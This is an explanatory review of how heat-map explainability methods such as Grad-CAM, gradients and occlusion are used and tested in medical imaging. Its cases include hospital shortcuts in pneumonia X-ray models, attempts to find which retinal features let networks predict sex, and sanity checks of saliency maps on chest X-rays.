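# Explainability methods as a source of new knowledge in medical imaging: what counts as a genuine discovery

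## Image models, heat maps and medical findings

Doctors and researchers use medical images such as X-rays, magnetic resonance scans, photographs of the retina and microscope slides of stained tissue. For most of the field's history, only people read these images, and they looked for the features they had been taught to look for. Since the early 2010s, artificial neural networks, computer programs that find patterns in large sets of examples, have done some of this work, and they match specialists on many tasks. They can also do some things that no specialist can, such as predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina.

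A network of this kind outputs a prediction without reasons. Explainability methods are techniques for finding out what in an image the prediction depended on. Most researchers use them to check a model or to win doctors' trust, but if a network detects something doctors do not know about, an explanation of the network might also teach it to them. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) calls this "machine teaching" and describes it as the purpose of explanations once a system is much stronger than people, as in chess or Go. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) states that explainability methods can reveal new imaging biomarkers. A biomarker is a measured characteristic, such as blood pressure, that indicates a biological state, a disease, a risk or a response to treatment.

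### How a network comes to predict a label

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The usual network for such data is the convolutional neural network, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. The kernel is typically 3 × 3, so at each position the network multiplies nine weights by the nine pixel values beneath them and adds the products. These sums form a new grid, called a feature map. One kernel may respond to vertical edges, another to outlines. The next layer applies its own kernels to these feature maps, so later layers can respond to more complicated patterns. The last layers combine the results into an output such as the probability of pneumonia.

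Nobody sets the weights by hand. Researchers collect images with known labels ("pneumonia", "no pneumonia") and run them through the network. A loss function, $L$, measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. For each weight $w$ the training program computes how the loss would change if $w$ grew slightly, and then moves $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w := w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

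The learning rate, $\alpha$, sets the size of the step. The program updates millions of weights at once and repeats this over many batches of images. Researchers use a second set of images to choose among settings, and ideally keep a third, the test set, untouched until the end.

Earlier methods typically worked from features that experts had defined in advance, such as measures of texture. A convolutional network does not need predefined features, so it can find signals that no expert specified. But training reinforces the use of anything in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether it is a sign of disease or a trace of the hospital's equipment.

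### A pneumonia model and its hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how much a model's performance can drop on X-rays from a new hospital system. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A network they trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana test is an example of external validation, which means testing a model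 or feature on patients from a different place or time than those it was developed on.

The network probably achieved much of its AUC of 0.931 by recognizing the hospital rather than disease in the lungs. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking the films by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, gave an AUC of 0.861, because most films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most films without it came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the films from each. Within a single hospital, where this information doesn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

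They tested this suspicion by training models on groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new films from those two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana films.

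The hospital is a confounder here, a factor that influences both the image and the label and so produces an association between them. It influenced the image through its scanners and file processing. It influenced the label through the patients it admitted and through record-keeping, since the labelling software counted a Mount Sinai film as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the data at hand without reflecting the disease or trait of interest. The metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark left or right could be a shortcut, because its appearance varied from site to site. Masking the token would not have solved the problem, because on average nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH film were each enough on their own to identify its origin with at least 95% certainty.

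External validation does not catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube. Because other hospitals use the same treatment, the model could do well there and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors and failed at new hospitals. They also warn that success on external data would not show that a model relied on signs of the disease.

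### Three ways to make a heat map

A heat map, also called a saliency map or an attribution map, is an overlay that shows how much each part of an image mattered to a model's output. The many methods for computing heat maps use different definitions of "mattered."

The oldest of the three recipes here uses the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model simple enough to read directly, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values. If the score is $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.1x_3$, the first pixel matters most and the third hardly at all. A deep network's score $S_c(I)$ for class $c$ is a far more complicated function of the image $I$, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

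$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

This calculation is close to the one used in training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the derivative is taken with respect to the pixels. The map's value at row $i$ and column $j$ is the size of the slope there, $M_{ij} = |w_{ij}|$. For a colour image, it is the largest absolute slope among the three colour channels. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map, which shows how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel. Because the formula drops the sign, the map does not distinguish pixels that would raise the score if brightened from those that would lower it.

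Gradient maps have fine detail but tend to look alike for different classes. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) to separate the classes, and it works on feature maps instead of pixels. They take the last convolutional layer, which responds to complex patterns and still preserves their position. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $y^c$ the score for class $c$. The first step gives each feature map a weight, $g_k$, which is the average of the gradient over all $Z$ positions $p$ in the map:

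$$g_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

The second step adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces every negative result with zero (the function ReLU does this):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k g_k A^k\right)$$

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 4 and 1, the result is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the spot is highlighted. Where the values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which becomes zero, and the spot stays dark. The map therefore shows only evidence in favour of the class. It is coarse, 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and software stretches it to the size of the image. This stretching produces the smooth coloured blobs seen in medical papers, and their soft edges carry no anatomical information.

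Grad-CAM became the standard choice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a review of 32 studies, found Grad-CAM or a closely related method in 21 of them. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method.

Occlusion needs no derivatives at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output for each position of the square. If $P_c(I)$ is the probability of the class for the intact image and $P_c(I_p)$ the probability with the square at position $p$, the importance of that position is the drop:

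$$O_p = P_c(I) - P_c(I_p)$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the feature map with the strongest response picked out the lettering, but covering the wheel changed the output most. Part of a network can therefore respond strongly to a feature that hardly affects the prediction.

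Of the three methods, occlusion comes closest to an experiment, since it involves altering the image and observing the result. But it is slow, because moving the square through 2,500 positions requires 2,500 runs of the network for one image. The size of the square also limits the detail of the map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced very similar maps with a small fraction of the computation.

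### Where, but not what

All of these methods produce a map of locations in the image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a network that identifies a bird, the northern flicker. The heat map marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the colour, the shape or both mattered. In their other example, a network estimates age from photographs of faces, and the maps for a small child, a young adult and a person over 60 all mark the eye region. A more detailed analysis, which traced the output back through separate channels of the network, pointed to large irises in the child and wrinkles in the oldest face. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a more extreme example, in which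 the map of evidence that a photograph of a dog shows a Siberian husky is nearly identical to the map of evidence that it shows a transverse flute.

This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to learn medicine from a model. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians examined heat maps from a network that predicts sex from the electrical trace of the heartbeat, which doctors do not know how to do. They could not name any clinically meaningful waveform that the model consistently reacted to.

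Someone therefore has to work out what the model is responding to in the highlighted areas. Usually a researcher studies them and proposes a named feature, which is a property that people can describe in words and measure without the model, such as the number of vessel branches. This proposal is a guess and has to be tested separately. The map may also highlight the wrong areas, a problem that researchers have studied mainly in chest X-rays.

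### Four claims

Reports that a network has led to a medical discovery tend to treat four claims as one: the image contains a signal, the model uses a certain feature, the feature differs between groups of patients, and the feature is useful in care. Each claim needs its own evidence, since one can be true even if the next is false.

The easiest claim to establish is that the image contains a signal. An AUC clearly above 0.5 on new patients is enough. But this claim is weak, because the signal could come from a metal token at the edge of the film. Only external validation and a search for confounders can begin to show that it comes from the body.

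Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works, for instance by claiming that it uses a certain feature, from explaining how the world works. Rudin's example from criminal justice shows how easily the first kind of explanation can be wrong. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data, so a simple rule based on race could still reproduce many of a model's predictions, and anyone who took that rule for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model used race. Similarly, a feature of the retina or of a tumour can correlate with a model's output without the model using it. Changing only that feature in the image and checking whether the output changes gives better evidence that the model uses it.

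Researchers can show that a feature differs between groups by measuring it directly, without the model. The usual measure is the effect size, $d$, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If women averaged 12 vessel branches and men 11, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, $d$ would be 0.5. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen woman would then have more branches than a randomly chosen man only about 64% of the time. Statistical significance is a poor substitute for effect size, since with 5,000 people in each group even a $d$ of 0.05 would usually be significant. The difference could also come from a confounder, such as age if the women in the sample were younger. And a real difference between groups does not show that the model used the feature.

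Usefulness in care is the hardest standard to meet. Studies of features meant to predict death or relapse often report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. If 20 of 1,000 patients with the feature die in a month, and 10 of 1,000 without it, the hazard ratio for that month is about 2. The feature may still add nothing to what doctors already know from, say, the stage of the tumour, or it may not change any treatment decision. Similarly, a network could really be able to identify a patient's sex from an image of the retina, yet this could have no direct use in a clinic, where the patient's sex is already on record.

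The seven cases that follow will stand or fall by which of these four claims their researchers established.

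## Retinal photographs: how men's and women's eyes differ

A fundus photograph is taken through the pupil and shows the back of the eye, mostly the retina, which is the light-sensitive tissue. The optic disc is the pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the large blood vessels enter and leave. The macula, to one side of the disc, provides sharp central vision and has the fovea at its centre. The largest vessels arch above and below the macula. The choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, is partly visible through it. Ophthalmologists examine these photographs for damage from diabetes, high blood pressure and glaucoma. They had never learned to tell a man's eye from a woman's, and few would have thought it possible.

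Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, showed that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. They trained it on photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. On other patients from these two sources, the AUC for sex was 0.97. The network also estimated age in the UK Biobank patients with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the average age for everyone. It did less well on smoking (AUC 0.71) and systolic blood pressure (an average error of 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 for guessing the average).

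The practical aim was to predict heart disease. Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict major cardiovascular events within five years, and it reached an AUC of 0.70 from the photograph alone. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, reached 0.72 both on its own and combined with the network. Adding the photograph therefore produced no measurable improvement, although the test group had only 105 events, so the study could have missed a small one.

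### Where the signal might be

To locate the signal, Poplin and colleagues used soft attention, in which a network learns how much weight to give each position in the image, and the weights serve as a heat map. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each prediction, without knowing what the prediction was, and ticked the anatomy that each map highlighted. For sex, they agreed on the optic disc in 78% of maps, the vessels in 71% and "nonspecific features" in 50%. The ophthalmologists also repeatedly mentioned the macula, according to a passage of the published paper quoted in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021). Together, the maps highlighted nearly everything that a doctor would name in a fundus photograph. They came from separate, smaller and weaker networks, so they do not explain the network that scored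 0.97.

Ophthalmologists began to guess what distinguished men's retinal photographs from women's. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) listed some of the guesses in a journal letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*: the distance from the disc to the fovea, the thickness of the choroid, the geometry of the vessels and even traces of mascara. They complained that nobody had replicated the result, that Google had not shared the model and that the heat maps were unspecific. Mascara would be a shortcut that external validation does not expose, like the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

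Dieck and colleagues then trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, and it was right 82.9% of the time. In occlusion maps of 120 photographs, covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of cases, and covering the centre of the macula in about half. Then they tried out specific ideas:

- They drew boxes around the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs by hand. The sizes, positions and distances of the boxes overlapped heavily between men and women.
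- In women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which might leave a visible mosaic in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so no mosaic, but the network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female. Dieck and colleagues dropped the idea.
- After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high scores, they noticed the angles at which the vessels leave the disc. These angles did correlate with sex.

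Their software had also evened out much of the colour in the photographs beforehand, so a network can do fairly well without most of the colour information.

Several groups have confirmed that models can predict sex from retinal photographs. Korot and colleagues, who are clinicians, trained a model on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs with an automated Google tool that requires no programming. It reached an AUC of 0.93 on UK Biobank and was right for 78.6% of 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its accuracy there was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea. This is some evidence that the model wasn't relying on mascara, since a smudge of make-up would be just as visible in an eye with a damaged fovea. AOP's *public release of ai that predicts biological sex from fundus images* (2024) reports that researchers in Japan released a model trained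 on more than 131,000 photographs, with an accuracy of 92%. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a weaker result from another group, an AUC of 0.80.

So the image contains a signal, and at least part of it probably comes from the eye. None of this work had established which named features the networks used.

### Fourteen hypotheses from a small model

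Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, proposed a four-phase method. They did not trust heat maps to explain a network, so they used them only to form hypotheses, which they then tested by measuring photographs that the network had never processed.

The researchers first trained a network. They used 4,746 photographs, some from a public collection called ODIR and some from Vancouver General Hospital, and left out eyes with visible disease so that the network could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. The AUC was 0.66 on new ODIR photographs and 0.73 on new Vancouver photographs, far below the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues achieved with about 540 times as many training images. A control network trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

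In the second phase, "Inspiration", the researchers looked at two kinds of picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient-based map, which gives a sharper overlay. In both sexes, it highlighted mainly the optic disc and vessels, and to some extent the fovea. Feature visualization changes a photograph step by step to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male" versions acquired thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges and more contrast. In the "female" versions the disc faded. From this the researchers took two themes, that men have more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc, and turned them into 14 measurable hypotheses, each with a predicted direction of difference. For example, the area around the disc should be darker in men, and a drawing of their vessels should contain more branches.

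A hypothesis formed by looking at one set of images needs testing on other images, because chance patterns in the first set may have suggested it. The third phase, "Exploration", therefore used 100 new photographs. But running 14 tests makes a false alarm more likely. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups do not really differ, and the usual threshold is 0.05. With 14 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or about 51%. Delavari and colleagues accepted this risk in the third phase and dealt with it in the fourth, "Verification", where they retested nine hypotheses on 400 more photographs and corrected for the number of tests.

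They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a researcher declares significant. It ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the one at rank $k$ by $m/k$:

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = p_{(k)} \times \frac{m}{k}$$

With nine tests, the smallest p-value is multiplied by 9, the next by 4.5, and so on. If an adjusted value is larger than the one ranked after it, the smaller value replaces it. Five features stayed below 0.05 after adjustment.

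### How much survived the retest

The table lists the nine features, starting with the five that held up on the retest. A minus sign means the difference on the retest was in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. "Temporal" means on the side of the temple. The present author calculated the last column.

| Feature (hypothesis) | d, 100 images | d, 400 images | Adjusted p, published | Adjusted p, two-sided |
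|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel nodes (more in men) | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Vessel branches (more in men) | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| Area around the disc (darker in men) | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Total vessel length (greater in men) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Vessel coverage, upper temporal quarter (greater in men) | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 | 0.097 |
| Optic disc area (larger in men) | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 | 0.35 |
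| Vessel coverage, lower temporal quarter (greater in men) | 0.51 | −0.05 | 0.404 | 0.81 |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph (greater in men) | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 | 0.83 |
| Vessel-free zone at the fovea (larger in women) | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.416 | 0.83 |

Every effect shrank in the retest. Some shrinkage was bound to happen, because with 50 images of each sex a feature needs a d of at least about 0.33 to pass the threshold. A feature whose true d is 0.25 passes only when chance inflates the estimate, which then falls again in the retest. Delavari and colleagues deliberately made the exploration set small so that only the largest effects would pass. But the drop for vessel branches is more than three standard errors by the present author's calculation, more than such selection would normally produce. The two sets of photographs may also have differed in some other way.

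An effect size of 0.3 is small. If the measurements follow bell curves with equal spread, the effect size translates into an AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A d of 0.3 gives an AUC of about 0.58. In the larger sample, men averaged 351 branches and women 335, with a standard deviation of about 60 in each group.

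There are also fewer than five separate findings, because nodes, branches and total length all come from the same computer-made line drawing of the vessels. A node is a point where a line forks or ends, and a branch is the stretch between two nodes, so one count nearly determines the other. Men averaged 349 nodes and women 333. The most direct measure of "more prominent vessels", the share of the photograph that vessels cover, was 0.145 in both sexes.

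Delavari and colleagues' p-values appear to come from one-sided t-tests, although the paper mentions only "a two-sample t-test". With 200 images of each sex, the test statistic is $t = 10d$. For nodes this is 2.99, which gives p = 0.0030 in a two-sided test (counting a difference in either direction) and p = 0.0015 in a one-sided test (counting only one direction). Multiplied by nine, these become 0.027 and 0.013, and the published value is 0.0136. The other four features that held match one-sided tests equally well. One-sided tests are defensible because each hypothesis had a direction, but most readers assume two-sided ones. With two-sided tests, three of the five features would stay below 0.05: nodes, branches and the darker area around the disc. However, the darker area would not have reached the retest, because its two-sided p-value in the exploration set would have been 0.087. That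 would leave nodes and branches, which are practically the same measurement.

In the exploration results, ten of the 14 measurements have p-values below 0.05, not nine as Delavari and colleagues write. The tenth, vessel coverage of the macula (p = 0.028), is missing from the table of retests. If they had retested it and found no significant difference, correcting for ten tests would have raised the p-values for both total length and upper temporal coverage to just above 0.05, even with one-sided tests.

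The 500 test photographs also came from at most 367 people. The Vancouver collection held 2,100 photographs of 1,167 patients, and 800 of those patients were used to train the network. A person's two eyes resemble each other, so a t-test that treats them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

These results concern only whether the features differ between men and women. Delavari and colleagues did not test whether the network uses them, for instance by darkening the area around the disc or erasing some vessel branches in a photograph.

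### Teaching people to tell the difference

Delavari and colleagues tested whether people could learn to use the features. They asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs to look at 100 pairs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the novices 52.0%, which is no better than guessing. Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation of the features and then 50 practice pairs with the correct answer shown after each. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

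This improvement brought people close to the network's performance. An AUC measures how often the man is correctly chosen from a random pair of one man and one woman, so 65.9% corresponds to an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 for the network. Delavari and colleagues suggest that their participants had learned everything the method had extracted from the network.

But the design can't show that the named features were responsible. Every participant received the explanation before practising, and no group practised with feedback alone. People can learn to sort images from feedback without being able to say what they go by, and there is reason to suspect that something like this happened here. If the five features were unrelated, their combined effect size would be the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes, which gives a d of 0.55 and an AUC of about 0.65 (present author's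 calculation). They overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, yet the participants did at least as well by eye.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online with a tutorial on vessel angles, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged only 54%. Judging single photographs is harder than choosing from pairs, but a score of 66% on pairs would correspond to about 61% on single photographs. So 50 rounds of feedback do not automatically teach people to recognize sex in the retina, and the features taught in Vancouver may have been better. Testing a group given feedback but no explanation would settle the question.

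### Height, eye length and pigment

Dieck and colleagues were replying to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues at Kagoshima University in Japan. Yamashita's group, who were ophthalmologists, measured retinal photographs of 112 young volunteers by hand. They recorded the shape of the disc, the course of the vessels and the colour of eight spots around the disc. A simple statistical model that combined these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78.

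Delavari and colleagues object that this group tested about 40 measurements on one set of eyes and did not correct for it. The objection is fair for the weaker results, such as the shape of the disc (p = 0.039), but the strongest colour differences had p-values below 0.001, which would stay below 0.05 even if multiplied by 40. In men, the area beside the disc was less green and less blue. Green counts most when software converts a colour photograph to grey, so this is much the same finding as the "darker" area that Delavari and colleagues reported three years later. The Kagoshima group has since found greener colour around the disc in women over 40 as well. The darker area is therefore the best supported of the five features, though also the least new.

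The vessel finding also had a precedent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Macular Vascular Geometry Changes With Sex and Age in Healthy Subjects*, photographed both eyes of 305 healthy people in China. In men, vessels covered more of the macula and formed a denser, more complex network than in women. The analysis accounted for each person contributing two eyes. Both groups found their differences without a sex-predicting neural network, although the Kagoshima group looked for them because of Google's result.

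A difference between the sexes may also be a by-product of something else, such as body size. Yamashita and colleagues tested this on Kumejima, an island in southwestern Japan. They combined 42 measurements from 1,653 healthy eyes into a "fundus sex index" that runs from 0 (typically male) to 1 (typically female) and has an AUC of 0.80. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) then compared the index with body height. Across all participants the correlation was −0.40, so taller people tended to have more "male" eyes. Among men alone it was 0.01, and among women −0.04. The overall correlation arose only because men are taller and have a lower index, so height does not explain the difference in the eyes.

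Eye length explained the index somewhat better. Men's eyes are longer on average (23.71 mm against 23.28 mm on Kumejima), and longer eyes had a more "male" index within each sex. But the correlations were only −0.12 in men and −0.13 in women, so eye length accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Smoking was another possible explanation, because 69.5% of the men on Kumejima smoked, compared with 15.1% of the women. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) found in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that smokers had a lower index overall, but again there was no difference between smokers and non-smokers within either sex.

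Pigment is harder to rule out. Fundus colour varies between ethnic groups, and Poplin and colleagues could predict ethnicity from the photographs. The images that Delavari and colleagues used came without ethnicity data, so if the ethnic mix differed between the men and the women, the darker area around the disc could reflect that. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Japanese results show the same colour difference in a far more uniform population.

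The cause of the colour difference is unclear. In 2020 the Kagoshima group suggested that men have a thinner choroid, which lets its large vessels show through and redden the picture. But in 2024 they cited measurements showing that the choroid under the fovea is thinner in women. Altered images generated with the StylEx method have also pointed to the choroidal vessels. At least part of the sex difference in the retina seems to develop in late childhood. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) followed 109 schoolchildren and found that the AUC for judging sex from fundus measurements rose from 0.56 at age 8.5 to 0.73 at 11.5, with a dip to 0.46 in between.

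At age 11.5, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that a network succeeds by combining many small differences, and that nobody should expect to find one telling feature. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d of about 2.7, which roughly 80 unrelated features with a d of 0.3 each would together produce (present author's calculation). But it is also possible that the networks rely on a few strong features that nobody has thought to measure. The Kumejima index does not rule this out, because it includes only features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure. In 2026 Yamashita and colleagues still described the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

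### From healthy eyes to diabetic ones

Delavari and colleagues first recognized sex from retinal photographs as a test of a method they hoped would also find signs of disease. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's small vessels that can lead to blindness. They selected 2,967 photographs of affected eyes and matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of the disease. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps marked the macula in women, and the disc and the large vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the group's earlier maps had marked much the same places in both sexes.

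From this they hypothesised that women with diabetes might be at greater risk of macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, and men at greater risk of proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new vessels grow. They acknowledge that a heat map cannot show which lesions a network uses, and that they had no healthy eyes from the same source for comparison. They did not measure any feature, so this work stops after the second of their four phases.

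The split between macula and disc may be unrelated to diabetes. Ilanchezian and colleagues had already trained a BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the scores, to predict sex from retinal photographs. According to Delavari and colleagues' own summary in 2023, most of that network's evidence for "male" came from the disc and most of its evidence for "female" from the macula. The contrast with healthy eyes therefore depends on which network is used for the comparison.

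The matching is also a problem for the hypothesis about men. Because Delavari and colleagues matched the sexes for severity, their networks could hardly have learned that proliferative disease is more common in men. In their sample it was slightly more common in women, with 59 photographs from women and 41 from men. Counting cases of macular oedema and proliferative retinopathy in an unmatched group of men and women with diabetes would test the hypothesis directly, without a network.

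## Chest X-rays: do heat maps show what the model uses?

In the retina studies, researchers used heat maps to guess what distinguishes men's eyes from women's. Such a guess is based on what the model uses only if the heat map shows that accurately. Researchers have tested this mostly on chest X-rays, because large public collections exist and radiologists can outline a collapsed lung or a patch of pneumonia to compare with the heat map.

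Researchers commonly use four tests to check whether a heat map reflects what a network has learned. The heat map should change when they replace the network's weights with random numbers. It should look similar when they train the same kind of network again on the same images. It should overlap the abnormality if the network relies on the abnormality. Removing the marked region from the image should change the network's output.

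### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and recomputed the heat map after each step. A map that still looks the same at the end cannot depend on anything the network learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only fit by memorizing the images. In their medical example, a heat map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, so it does not explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

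Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from it. Maps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

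Delavari and colleagues' Guided Grad-CAM maps of the retina mainly highlighted the optic disc and vessels. An edge detector would probably mark the same places, since they have some of the sharpest edges in a retinal photograph.

A third group of methods multiplies the gradient by the image itself. For pixel $i$ with brightness $x_i$ and a class score $S$, the simplest version is:

$$M_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

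Where the image is black, $x_i$ is zero, so the map is zero there whatever the weights are. The outline of a bright object can therefore stay visible even if the gradients are random. Integrated gradients, a popular method, averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the real one. It has the same property if the blank image is black. Adebayo and colleagues could make out a bird in such maps even after they had randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched the original map at all.

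Whether a method passes depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. A common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. By SSIM, Grad-CAM maps of photographs stayed about as close to the original maps as Guided Backpropagation maps did, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

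The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, because it marked the right object and its map looked different from that of a random network. It probably failed the original test because a photograph of a single bird contains little else to mark, so a good map and a meaningless one can look alike. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Passing is also weak evidence in a method's favor, because a map can change with the model's weights and still mark the wrong places.

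### Eight methods on two X-ray collections

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied these tests to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used 10,675 images from a collection for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), with each pneumothorax outlined, and 14,863 from a collection for detecting pneumonia, with a box around each area of pneumonia.

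Arun and colleagues measured overlap by treating every pixel of a heat map as a prediction. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the map marks. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two over all possible cut-offs for marking a pixel. A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores about the share of the image that the abnormality covers, which is usually small.

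Arun and colleagues also built a map by averaging all the outlines in the other images, so it is the same for every patient. This average map scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. Of the eight methods, only XRAI, which rates whole regions instead of single pixels, did better, with 0.224 and 0.519. Grad-CAM did not beat the average map on either collection. Networks that the team trained directly on the outlines or boxes reached 0.404 and 0.596.

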